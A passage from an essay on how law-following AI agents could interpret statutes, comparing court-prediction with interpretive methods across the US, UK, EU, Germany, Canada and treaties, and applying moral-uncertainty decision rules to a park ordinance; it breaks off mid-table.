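Bruhl rejects reopening finished cases because it would be too disruptive. Applying the new method only to new statutes would protect legislators who had relied on the old one, but he doubts that Congress relies on it much. Judges would also have to interpret each statute by the method in use when it was passed. Courts and commentators mostly favour applying the new method to all statutes, old and new, while keeping old rulings. Michigan is an exception, because its textualist judges overruled many old results. Another exception followed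 *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court narrowed a rule about deferring to agencies without abolishing it. Some lower courts then decided that they had to re-examine rulings made under the older, looser version.

If no court has ruled on memorial trucks, the judges who hear the neighbour's case will therefore probably use the method they follow at the time, even though the ordinance dates from 1950. The agent also can't safely predict their ruling on the truck from the ruling on the skateboard. Bruhl points out that if old rulings survive a change of method, courts may end up treating wagons as vehicles but not skateboards, only because they ruled on each under a different method.

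The bad man would care only about the law on the date of judgment, but a law-following agent also has reason to care about the law on the date of the act. If a binding ruling forbids memorial trucks in May, the agent should not book one then, even if it expects new judges to overrule the ban. If a binding ruling allows them, the agent can book the truck but should mention any serious risk that the law will change. It should try to predict the later court's decision only when the question is open.

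Judges who apply another system's law have a similar reason for caution. In 1975 the California Supreme Court overturned its long-standing reading of the state's civil code on accidents where the victim was partly at fault. In his article on state statutes, Bruhl suggests that a federal court might have been unwise to make that change, because it would have known less than the state court about California's tort law, juries and legislature. An agent acting for one client is in an even weaker position to make such a change.

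### Three judges and a truck

A prediction can depend heavily on which judges hear the case. Suppose an appeals court has five judges and assigns each case to a random panel of three. A textualist vote is a vote that the truck is a vehicle and must stay out. From the judges' past opinions, the agent estimates that the chance of a textualist vote is 90 per cent each for Judges A and B, 60 per cent for Judge C, and 30 per cent each for Judges D and E. For simplicity, assume that the votes are independent.

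The truck loses if at least two of the three judges vote against it. For a panel of A, C and D, this can happen in four ways:

- all three vote against it: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162
- only A and C do: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378
- only A and D do: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108
- only C and D do: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018

The total is 0.666, or about 67 per cent. The court has ten possible panels, which are equally likely.

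| Panel | Number of such panels | Chance of a ruling against the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 92% |
| A and B, with D or E | 2 | 86% |
| A or B, with C, and D or E | 4 | 67% |
| A or B, with D and E | 2 | 47% |
| C, D and E | 1 | 34% |

Before the draw, the chance of a ruling against the truck is the average over all ten panels, about 66 per cent. If the agent acts on the more likely result, it refuses.

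Now suppose the court draws A, C and D, but A falls ill and E takes the seat. The chance of a ruling against the truck drops from 67 to 34 per cent, and the agent's answer changes from no to yes. If A instead leaves permanently and the successor votes like D and E, the average over all panels falls from 66 to 46 per cent. The agent would then begin booking trucks in every town under that court, although the wording of the ordinance had not changed.

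An agent that used the court's method might not change its answer after A retired. If the court had a binding text-first framework that stayed in force, as Michigan's did after a change of majority, the agent would keep refusing. It would be more consistent than the agent that predicts rulings, but it would be wrong more often about what the judges would do.

The agent also needn't act on the more likely result. O'Keefe and colleagues think agents should probably sometimes be able to take actions that may turn out to be unlawful, at least under some laws, but they leave open how much risk is acceptable. If a developer allowed bookings only when the chance of an adverse ruling was below 20 per cent, the agent would refuse whichever panel sat, so A's retirement would make no difference.

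The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because judges on a panel discuss the case and may persuade one another. If they usually come to agree with the most forceful of the three, replacing that judge could matter much more than these figures suggest.

O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related worry that a single trial judge could change the law for every law-following agent. People would have a strong incentive to put pressure on that judge, and even an honest judge's odd views or mistakes would affect all of those agents. They suggest that panels of federal trial judges, drawn at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these agents. Drawing from a large pool would reduce each judge's influence. In the five-judge court, A sits on six of the ten panels, while in a pool of 600 judges, any one judge would have a 1 in 200 chance of sitting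 on a given panel.

### Predictions and reasons

Predicting how a court would rule doesn't justify an answer. If the council asks why the agent booked the truck and is told that two of three judges would probably have allowed it, the council learns nothing about the ordinance. Lawfare's workshop report says an AI that only predicts judgments is not enough, because explaining legal conclusions plays a crucial role in the legal system. It describes systems that set out a legal argument in steps that a reader can check.

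An agent could predict the result and then set out the legal argument that best supports it. That argument may be a rationalisation, but looking for it is still a useful check. If the agent can't find any argument that a judge could put in an opinion, its prediction may rest on something improper.

A related objection is that a supreme court can't decide a case by predicting what the supreme court will do. Each justice would be partly predicting their own vote, so the justices need some other way to decide. This is a good argument against treating prediction as a complete theory of law. But an agent has no vote, so it can still rely on prediction unless the justices start asking agents how to decide.

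Accurate predictions can also reproduce a court's bias. Suppose local judges tend to favour veterans' groups over peace groups on identical facts. An agent that has learned this pattern might book the veterans' truck and refuse to book a peace group's van for the same spot. A developer can swap the groups' names to test whether the prediction changes and, if it does, train the agent to ignore who is asking.

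Judges' politics are much harder to deal with. Brudney and Baum's findings suggest that an agent could often improve its predictions by considering them. Most people would not think a judge's party makes an act legal, but if the agent excludes politics along with bribery and bias, it has to ask how the judges would rule on legal grounds alone, which mostly means using their method of interpretation. The problem is worse if a government has packed or frightened its courts, because an agent that simply predicted their rulings would help the government do whatever those courts would approve.

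### Questions that no court hears

The truck may never reach a court, but the agent can still sensibly ask how a court would rule, because courts rule on local ordinances all the time. O'Keefe and colleagues point to a harder group of cases. Many legal rules bind the executive branch of the US government but are unlikely ever to come before a judge in a form the judge could decide. An agent working for a government department might find no past rulings on such a rule and have little basis for predicting one. It could still use the method that courts apply to other statutes, so borrowing the courts' method works better here than predicting their decisions.

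If every agent follows the courts, judges may also hear fewer new arguments. Bruhl (2014) points out in *Following Lower-Court Precedent* that the US Supreme Court is rarely the first court to consider a question, so it can learn from what lower courts have said. Lower courts will have less to say if agents prevent most of the disputes that would have raised the question. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Before 2017, no federal appeals court had read Title VII as Gorsuch later did, so an agent would have predicted that a worker in Gerald Bostock's position would lose.

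But that prediction would not have justified refusing to help him sue. An agent uses court-tracking to judge which acts are likely to be illegal, and it is not illegal to bring an honest claim that will probably fail. The agent can decline to book the truck and still help the veterans ask a judge to allow it, using an argument that no court has accepted yet.

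## What should an agent do when countries read statutes differently?

Suppose the veterans have sister associations in Manchester, Munich and Toronto, and each asks the same agent to book an army truck for a park with the same rule. An agent that follows the court with jurisdiction has to know how English, German and Canadian judges read statutes, and American case law is a poor guide to that.

### How leading courts outside the United States read statutes

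British judges openly read statutes in light of their purpose. A 1990 Act regulated human embryos, which it defined as live embryos "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later learned to create embryos by cloning, which involves no fertilisation, and a campaign group argued that the Act did not cover them. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the Act did cover them. Parliament had wanted to regulate all embryos created outside the body, and in 1990 it knew of only one way to create them.

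British judges are more cautious about parliamentary debates, which they refused to consult until *Pepper v Hart* (1992). Teachers at a private school had paid a fifth of the normal fees for their own sons, and they owed tax on the "cost" of this benefit. The dispute was whether "cost" meant the average cost of educating a boy or the extra cost of adding one, which was very small because the school had spare places. A minister had told Parliament that the tax would fall only on the extra cost, and the House of Lords followed his statement. It allowed judges to use such statements only if the statute is ambiguous, obscure or absurd in its effect, the speaker is a minister or another promoter of the bill, and the statement is clear.

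The UK Supreme Court reaffirmed in *R (O) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022), a case about the fee for registering a child as a British citizen, that official reports and explanatory notes can reveal a statute's purpose but can't displace words that are clear in context and produce no absurdity. The court reasoned partly that citizens should be able to rely on what they read in an Act, which is close to Scalia's argument from notice. In 2025 it applied these principles in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* and held that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex. British judges don't need *Bostock*'s reasoning to protect gay and transgender employees, because the Act lists sexual orientation and gender reassignment separately from sex.

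The Court of Justice of the European Union looks at a provision's wording, context and aims. EU legislation now exists in 24 languages, and every version is equally authentic. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court told national judges that they must compare the versions and should consider the law's aims and its state of development on the day they apply it. The second instruction leaves some room for dynamic interpretation.

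The language versions differed in *Vnuk* (2014). A tractor reversing in a Slovenian farmyard had knocked a man off a ladder. The English version of an EU directive required insurance for the "use" of vehicles, while the French version used the word "circulation", which suggests traffic on roads. The Court held that the insurance had to cover the farmyard too, because the directive's purpose was to protect accident victims. An agent that had read only the French text could easily have told the farmer that he needed no insurance.

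German lawyers learn four criteria for interpreting statutes. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) traces them to the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny and, in their modern form, to Karl Larenz. Grammatical interpretation looks at the meaning of the words, systematic interpretation at their place in the law, and historical interpretation at what the legislature intended. Objective-teleological interpretation considers the subject the law regulates and the ethical principles behind it, without asking what the legislature wanted. In one of Ringe's examples, the Federal Constitutional Court decided whether Bremen's law on holidays covered postal workers whose employer was not the state of Bremen. The court cited the statute's wording, which covered public bodies operating in Bremen, and the debates over it, which mentioned all employees in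 the state's territory.

The list of criteria does not rank them, and Ringe reports a long-standing consensus that their exact definitions are unsettled. However, in its *Order of the First Senate of 6 June 2018* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court held that judges may not replace the legislature's clear decision with their own. The case concerned a statute that allowed fixed-term contracts without a special reason only for people who had not worked for the employer before. The Federal Labour Court had read it to allow such contracts with former employees after three years. The Constitutional Court rejected that reading because the parliamentary record showed that the legislature had not wanted such a time limit.

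Canada's Supreme Court adopted the scholar Elmer Driedger's one-sentence "modern principle" in *Rizzo & Rizzo Shoes* (1998). Under it, judges read a statute's words in their entire context and ordinary sense, in harmony with the statute's scheme, its object and the legislature's intention. In that case, a chain of shoe shops had gone bankrupt, and Ontario law gave severance pay to workers whose employment was "terminated by an employer". A lower court held that the bankruptcy, not the employer, had ended the jobs. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers, noting that otherwise those dismissed the day before the bankruptcy would get severance pay and those dismissed the day after would not. The principle lists what judges should consider, but it depends on the assumption that these considerations can be brought into harmony.

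They can't be in the truck case, where the evidence conflicts by design. The table gives a rough prediction of how each court would handle the case if it read the ordinance as it reads ordinary legislation.

| Court system | Use of the council's minutes | May the truck stand in the park? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Only if the words are unclear or absurd in effect | Uncertain, because a judge may find "vehicle" clear despite the purpose |
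| European Union | Allowed, but the ban's aims usually count for more | Probably |
| Germany | One of the four criteria, and a clear decision by the lawmaker binds | Probably not |
| Canada | Part of the context from the start | Probably not, because the words and the intention agree |

These courts have more in common than the table suggests. *Interpreting Statutes* (MacCormick and Summers, 1991) collects studies of nine countries, including Argentina, Germany, the UK and the US, and concludes that judges in all of them use much the same eleven types of argument. Most of these concern language, the surrounding legal system, or purposes and values, while appeals to the legislature's intention can support any of the others. The book also proposes a default order: judges start with the language, then consider the legal system, and turn to purposes and values only if there is reason to go further.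 It is older than *Pepper v Hart*, so some of its detail is out of date, but its list of arguments still describes the cases above well.

### Nearly the same words under two court systems

To show how much courts' methods matter, a comparison must involve courts that read the same text. Data protection law offers such a comparison. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, while the UK still applied EU law. When the UK stopped applying EU law at the end of 2020, it kept a copy of the regulation, the UK GDPR. British judges do not have to follow rulings that the EU's Court of Justice has made since then, but they may take them into account.

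Article 22 of both versions gave people a right not to be subject to a "decision based solely on automated processing" if it seriously affects them. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Court reasoned that "decision" is a broad word, and that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection, since the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

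A British judge reading the same words could have disagreed. In everyday English, a score is something people use to make a decision, and *R (O)* requires judges to respect words that are clear in context. The disagreement would have come from a difference in method, but it was not inevitable, because a judge who followed *Quintavalle* might well have closed the same gap.

Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's Article 22 with new articles. These define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and allow more such decisions than before. If an agent now advises a lender in London differently from a lender in Munich, it may be applying the same method to different texts.

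British courts have also chosen to agree with the Court of Justice. In 2023 that court held that people can claim compensation under the GDPR for harm such as distress without showing that it was serious. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), where a pension administrator had posted police officers' statements to out-of-date addresses, the English Court of Appeal was free to require serious harm but decided not to.

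When courts in two countries give different answers, an agent should check whether the statutes' wording differs, whether the laws around them differ, and whether one court has to follow a ruling that the other can ignore. The agent has good reason to attribute the disagreement to interpretive method only if it finds none of these differences.

### Treaties

Treaties come with an official method, which Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) set out.

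1. Article 31 tells the reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader also considers the parties' later agreements and practice, and other relevant rules of international law.
2. Article 32 allows drafting records as a supplement, to confirm the result or to settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous, obscure or absurd.
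3. Article 33 treats each official language version as equally authoritative. If a difference remains, the reader takes the meaning that best reconciles the versions, having regard to the treaty's purpose.

These rules also count as customary law, so they apply to countries that never joined the Convention, such as the United States.

The Warsaw Convention of 1929, whose only official language was French, made airlines liable for a passenger's *lésion corporelle*, or bodily injury. Israel's Supreme Court allowed claims for purely mental harm from passengers whose plane was hijacked to Entebbe in 1976. In *Eastern Airlines v. Floyd* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused such claims from passengers whose plane had lost all its engines before the crew restarted one. The American judges asked what the French phrase had meant to lawyers in 1929. By their account, the Israeli court had thought good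 policy favoured a broader reading. Both courts were reading the same words, so their difference in method is much clearer than any in the data protection cases.

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that states deploy agents that refuse to break a designated treaty. They think such agents could apply the Vienna rules, but they expect them to have trouble finding reliable evidence. Drafting records are often scattered, and those for nearly all Council of Europe agreements are closed. Evidence of later practice is easier to find but also easier to fake. They cite the Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. A state could publish false reports of how governments apply a treaty in the same way.

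The instruction to consider other relevant rules of international law could also keep an agent searching indefinitely. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the agent consult one other body of rules at a time, perhaps chosen at random, and stop when it finds guidance. That would save time, but two agents that started with different bodies of rules could read the same clause differently.

They also distinguish the best reading of a treaty, which a neutral judge would reach, from one that is merely defensible and suits the agent's own government. Government lawyers often argue for the defensible reading, and Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that never did so. But if every agent favours its own state, each side may sincerely report that it is complying while the other sees a breach. In war, refusing to act whenever the treaty is unclear can also be dangerous. Lawfare's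 workshop report warns that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers who depend on it.

States can avoid some of these problems when they draft a new treaty. The Vienna rules let them give terms a special meaning, and Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that they also agree on their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal. The tribunal could rule on imaginary cases before any agent faced them in practice. An agent would then have a single court to follow, which few existing treaties provide. The main risk is that the tribunal's rulings could depart from what the states agreed to, and every agent would follow those rulings.

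### Do models carry American law abroad?

An agent may follow American law by default even when its developer intends it to follow local law. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". With no further instruction, about 24 per cent of the answers to English prompts assumed American law. Most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer, that share rose to 74.5 per cent.

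A chatbot can list the rules of three countries, but an agent usually has to pick one, such as when it files a form.

The default depended heavily on language. With the same instruction to give one answer, 53.3 per cent of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law, and hardly any assumed American law. All seven models, including the Chinese ones, showed this pattern, so the fact that American companies make many models can't be the whole explanation. Assuming a country from the prompt's language is most dangerous for people whose language doesn't match their country, such as a Chinese speaker in Munich or an English speaker almost anywhere outside the US. *Location Not Found* (2026) also found an American default in multilingual models. It was strongest for questions about language and about state and country, with bias scores of roughly 0.23 to 0.30, compared with 0.07 for leisure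 and culture.

Naming the country solves much of the problem. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. For example, suppose a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval after the purchase, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the question named one place and when the model had to match all three places to their legal conclusions.

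| Model | One place named | All three matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 40.5 |

The low scores may overstate the confusion. GPT-5.6 matched each place correctly in 47 to 51 per cent of cases, only slightly more often than it matched all three, so it must have got all three wrong in at least 42 per cent of cases. Trouble with the task's format could partly explain these failures. Even so, the results suggest that an agent should handle one country's law at a time.

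These studies show that models may assume the wrong country's law, but not that they read foreign law by American methods, which is a different mistake. An agent could find the right German statute and then refuse to look at the parliamentary record because it had learned from Scalia that judges shouldn't. This is plausible because English-language writing on method is full of American debates. *Legal Methodology in Germany* (Zimmermann, 2022) describes method as a legal discipline of its own in Germany but not in England, though much of the German literature is in German.

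A simple, direct test would be to give a model the same statute, purpose and debates, tell it that the law comes from Ohio, Ontario or Bavaria, and see whether its use of the debates changes in the right direction. Ringe's benchmark tests the more basic skill of recognising the four German criteria in court decisions. Four models averaged between 70.4 and 79.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed arguments and false alarms. They were usually best at recognising arguments from wording and worst at recognising arguments from the legal system. So a model that learns German method by reading cases may well learn the textual part best.

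### Local method, home method or a blend

A developer with customers in many countries could tell the agent to use each country's own method, to use the method of the developer's home country everywhere, or to combine a shared set of core rules with local ones.

Using the developer's home method in every country is the easiest approach to test and explain. An American developer could write down one version of textualism and apply it for every customer. But that method would often fit foreign law badly. An instruction to follow the ordinary meaning of the English text makes little sense for an EU directive with 23 other authentic language versions. Canadian legislators know that their judges will read a statute in light of its purpose, so an agent that ignores the purpose may misread what they enacted. People in Toronto would also have good reason to object if a company in California had in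 effect chosen how to read their laws.

The local method avoids this and usually gives the best prediction of what a court would do. It is harder to build, because the developer needs reliable information about each country's courts and a way to test the agent against them. That information may be scarce for small countries with few published decisions. The agent should use the method of the country whose law applies, which may not be where the user or the court is. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that AI systems must keep the question of which court may hear a case separate from the question of which country's law applies. EU law has one regulation on which court may hear a case and another on which country's law governs a contract. If a Munich firm signs a contract under English law, a German court may hear the dispute, but the agent should read any English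 statute as an English judge would.

A blend could start from what MacCormick and Summers found in common. In every country, the agent would read the words, then the rest of the law, then the evidence of purpose. If they all agreed, it would act without asking which of them a local judge would put first. If they conflicted, it would look up the local rule, such as *Pepper v Hart*'s conditions or the German court's respect for clear legislative decisions. This takes less work than using a separate method for each country and should give the same answers in most cases. It can fail if the shared steps miss a conflict. For example, an agent that never opened the German parliamentary record would not have known that the three-year rule contradicted it. So the agent should at least collect every kind of evidence that local judges use before it concludes that nothing conflicts.

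Averaging the methods of different countries would be a mistake. If German judges would exclude the truck and the EU's judges would admit it, no court that the veterans in Munich could face would use a compromise between the two methods.

The best default is therefore the local method, with the shared core as a shortcut and as a fallback where little is known. But finding the right country probably matters more than finding the right method. If two countries' laws give different answers to one question in five, and the agent assumes the wrong country 5 per cent of the time, it will give 10 wrong answers in every 1,000. If methods diverge on only 1 question in 1,000, always using the wrong method would add about one more. When a request doesn't show which country's law applies, the agent should ask, as Wang and Suresh recommend. If it can't ask, it should say at the start which country it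 has assumed. The benchmark *WildSEEK* (2026) already marks answers down for treating American law as the default without saying so.

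## How can an agent weigh several methods at once?

Even when an agent knows which country's law applies, the courts there may have no settled method of interpretation. The four methods would then remain split two against two on the truck question. The agent could give each method a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and let all four influence what it does. Philosophers have worked out several ways to do this for normative uncertainty in ethics, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right.

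### From ethics to the courts

Catholic theologians were debating in the sixteenth century what to do when Church authorities disagreed about a moral question. The philosopher Ted Lockhart published what seems to be the modern debate's first article in 1977 and its first book, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, in 2000.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates the problem with a doctor called Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will live with 50 units of welfare. If Charlotte gets it, she will live with 100. If Susan splits the drug, each will have 49. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

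Giving everything to Anne is worth 50 on either view. Giving everything to Charlotte is worth 0 or 100, which averages 50. Splitting the drug is worth 49 or 98, which averages 73.5. Susan knows that splitting is not the best option on either view, but MacAskill and colleagues think she would be reckless to do anything else. Asking the council first about the truck is a similar option for the agent.

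Cox (2023) brought this problem into law in *The Uncertain Judge*. She asks what judges should do when they know the facts, the laws and the theories of judging, but are not sure which theory is correct. She calls a complete theory of how to decide cases a "jurisprudence", and an interpretive method is only one part of it. She assumes that some jurisprudence is correct but does not argue for a particular one. The decision that the correct jurisprudence requires may then differ from the decision that is rational for a judge who is unsure. According to a review in Jotwell, a conscientious but uncertain textualist might rationally have to decide like a purposivist.

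This distinction avoids a contradiction that the philosopher Brian Weatherson pointed out in ethics. Suppose a judge is 90 per cent sure that she may either reverse a ruling or send the case back, and 10 per cent sure that she may only send it back. Sending it back is the safe choice, but if caution were a rule of law, she would have to conclude that reversing is definitely wrong while believing that it is probably allowed. Cox instead treats caution as advice about rational choice, so the judge can think that reversing is probably lawful and still have a good reason not to do it. Similarly, an agent that asks the council has not concluded that the truck is illegal.

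Cox thinks the problem is harder for judges than for people making moral choices, because a judge's decision binds later courts. An agent's reading doesn't set precedent, so methods designed for ethics may work better for an agent than for a court.

### Why not follow the likeliest method?

The simplest response to doubt is the favourite-theory rule, under which the agent acts on the method it thinks most likely to be correct. Cox suspects that many lawyers take this rule for granted, and gives two main arguments against it.

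She imagines a judge who has 45 per cent credence in a theory of law that considers only how well a ruling fits existing law, 30 per cent in one that balances fit against justice, and 25 per cent in one that considers only justice. The first theory supports one ruling, and the other two support the opposite ruling. If the judge follows the first theory because she finds it the most likely, she chooses a ruling that she thinks has a 55 per cent chance of being wrong.

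A judge who follows the rule also ignores how serious a mistake would be. In another of Cox's examples, the judge is 90 per cent confident in her favourite theory, which implies that one of her two options is slightly wrong. The rival theory, in which she has 10 per cent confidence, implies that the other option is appallingly wrong. Cox does not claim that the rival should always win in such cases, but she thinks a rational judge would at least consider the difference in seriousness.

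MacAskill and colleagues add that the rule depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the agent's credences are 0.40 in textualism, 0.30 in purposivism, 0.05 in intentionalism and 0.25 in dynamic interpretation. Textualism is the favourite, so the agent does not book the truck. Then the developer notices that Gorsuch and Kavanaugh practise different versions of textualism, and gives each version 0.20, so the total for textualism is still 0.40. Purposivism is now the favourite, so the agent books the truck, even if both versions of textualism forbid it.

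Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a refined form of the rule and propose treating two versions of a theory as one only if they will never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a realistic person would then have very little credence in any theory, even their favourite. This is a serious problem for textualism, which could have hundreds of versions.

### Adding up the scores

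The expected-choiceworthiness rule uses all the credences and the stakes as well. It requires a score for each option under each theory, showing how strong the reasons for that option would be if the theory were correct. Let *p*₁ be the credence in the first theory and *s*₁(*a*) the score of option *a* under it, and so on for *n* theories. The expected choiceworthiness of *a* is

EC(*a*) = *p*₁*s*₁(*a*) + *p*₂*s*₂(*a*) + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ(*a*),

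and the rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by comparing moral doubts with doubts about facts. In their example, Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. Weighting outcomes by their probability is the standard way to handle doubts about facts, so they take it as the default for moral doubts too. An agent that doubts whether a truck on a pedestal is a "vehicle" may likewise be unable to tell whether its doubt is about how people use the word or about which method is right.

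Cox adapts the rule from Lockhart and applies it to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. To do so, the Court had to abandon *Plessy v. Ferguson*, an 1896 ruling that allowed "separate but equal" facilities. *Brown* was about the Constitution, but the calculation would work the same way for a statute. Cox imagines two judges, Hector and Diomedes, who agree on the scores but have different credences.

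| Theory | Abandon *Plessy* | Follow *Plessy* | Hector's credence | Diomedes's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common law constitutionalism (constitutional law develops case by case) | 8 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Originalism (the drafters' understanding governs) | 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Natural law (courts must overturn immoral rulings) | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For Hector, abandoning *Plessy* scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.9, and following it scores 2.0. His favourite theory alone would have given the same answer. Diomedes is an originalist, and under Cox's simplified version of originalism he should follow *Plessy*. But abandoning it scores 4.7 for him and following it scores 4.6, so he votes to abandon it, though he remains an originalist. Cox suggests that such reasoning could help explain why *Brown* was unanimous, but she does not say that the justices reasoned this way.

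The example shows that the rule can lead a judge away from her favourite theory, but a small change in the scores would reverse Diomedes's result. Cox notes that if following *Plessy* scored 7 instead of 6 under originalism, the total for following it would rise to 5.3 and he would vote to keep segregation. Many originalists would also reject Cox's scores, because they think originalism supports *Brown*.

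A third option can score highest overall even if it isn't ranked first under the judge's favourite theory. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of parts of Oracle's software was fair use, without deciding whether such code can be copyrighted. Cox imagines a judge who is 70 per cent confident in a theory that would deny copyright altogether. Under that theory, a fair-use ruling scores 8 out of 10, and under the judge's other two theories it scores 10 and 5. Weighted by the judge's confidence in each theory, the fair-use ruling scores 8.1 and the ruling against copyright 8.0. Cox thought the Court should have settled the copyright question, but she admits she might not have decided differently as a judge.

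### Scoring the truck

The agent can book the truck, leave it out, or ask the council first. Suppose it has the credences given above and scores each option under each method as follows, with 10 for the best available option if that method is correct.

| Method | Credence | Book it | Leave it out | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textualism | 0.40 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Purposivism | 0.30 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
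| Intentionalism | 0.05 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Dynamic interpretation | 0.25 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

If textualism is correct, booking the truck breaks the ordinance, while asking only wastes a little time. If purposivism is correct, leaving the truck out denies the veterans something lawful and protects nobody. Asking scores lowest under dynamic interpretation, because we suppose the councillors may apply the old rule out of habit.

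The totals are:

- Book it: 0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.45
- Leave it out: 0.40 × 10 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.65
- Ask first: 0.40 × 9 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.05 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 = 8.20

So the agent should ask the council, although asking is not the best option under any of the methods.

The choice in this case hardly depends on the exact credences, which are guesses. Textualism and intentionalism, the two methods that forbid the truck, have a combined credence of 0.45. Asking remains the best choice as long as that figure is between about 0.26 and 0.78, provided the developer keeps the proportions within each pair of methods. The choice depends more on how useful asking is. If the council won't meet until after the ceremony, asking might be worth two points less under every method. Its total would then drop to 6.20, and the agent would leave the truck out.

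The scores are harder to justify than the credences. A jurisprudence in Cox's sense covers everything that bears on a judge's decision, including how bad a mistake would be, but an interpretive method implies only that the booking is lawful or unlawful. The developer must also judge how bad an unlawful booking is compared with a needless refusal, and textualists could disagree about that as much as anyone else.

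### When there is only a ranking

If the developer can't defend the scores, the agent can still use each method's ranking of the options. It could give each method a vote for its top option, weighted by the agent's credence in that method. Booking the truck then gets 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, leaving it out gets 0.45, and asking gets 0, so the agent books the truck.

This vote ignores second choices, and MacAskill and colleagues show why that can go badly wrong. Julia, a judge, is very confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She has three moral theories:

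- 35 per cent credence in a theory that ranks convicting first, a retrial second and acquitting last
- 34 per cent in one that ranks a retrial first, acquitting second and convicting last
- 31 per cent in one that ranks acquitting first, a retrial second and convicting last

Both the favourite-theory rule and the vote require her to convict, although conviction ranks last on two theories with a combined credence of 65 per cent. A retrial ranks first or second on all three theories.

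MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule instead, which comes from voting theory. An option gets one point for each option below it in a theory's ranking. The agent multiplies those points by its credence in the theory and adds up the results across theories. The full version also subtracts a point for each option above, which matters only if there are ties. With credences expressed as percentages, convicting gets 70 points, acquitting gets 96 and a retrial gets 134.

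Many voting theorists prefer rules that choose whichever option beats every other head-to-head. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules because when someone becomes more confident in a theory, the recommended option can become worse by that theory's own standard. This can't happen under the Borda rule.

For the truck, though, the Borda rule gives the same answer as the simple vote. Booking it gets 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 points, leaving it out gets 2 × 0.45 = 0.90, and asking gets 1.00 because it is second under every method. The rule scores asking halfway between the best and worst options, although under textualism it was nearly as good as the best. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the Borda rule only for theories that rank options without specifying how far apart they are.

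### Putting the scores on one scale

The agent may also know the gaps between options within each method but have no common unit for comparing them across methods. An eight-point gap under textualism might then matter more or less than an eight-point gap under purposivism. Lockhart suggested giving every theory the same maximum and minimum. On a scale from 0 to 1, booking the truck would total 0.55, leaving it out would total 0.45, and asking would total about 0.71.

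MacAskill and colleagues object that Lockhart's scale gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every option at the top or the bottom. Suppose someone has 1 per cent credence in a theory that treats every lie as absolutely wrong, and 99 per cent in a utilitarian theory whose scale extends to the agony of ten billion people. On Lockhart's scale, one lie is as bad under the first theory as all that agony is under the second. Because of their 1 per cent credence in the first theory, the person would have to avoid lying to a murderer, even to save their family.

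They propose giving every method's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. Textualism's scores for the truck are 2, 10 and 9, with an average of 7. The agent subtracts 7 from each to get −5, 3 and 2, then divides by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is about 3.56. It does the same for the other methods and weights the results by its credence in each method.

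| Method | Book it | Leave it out | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textualism | −1.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Purposivism | 1.02 | −1.36 | 0.34 |
| Intentionalism | −1.40 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
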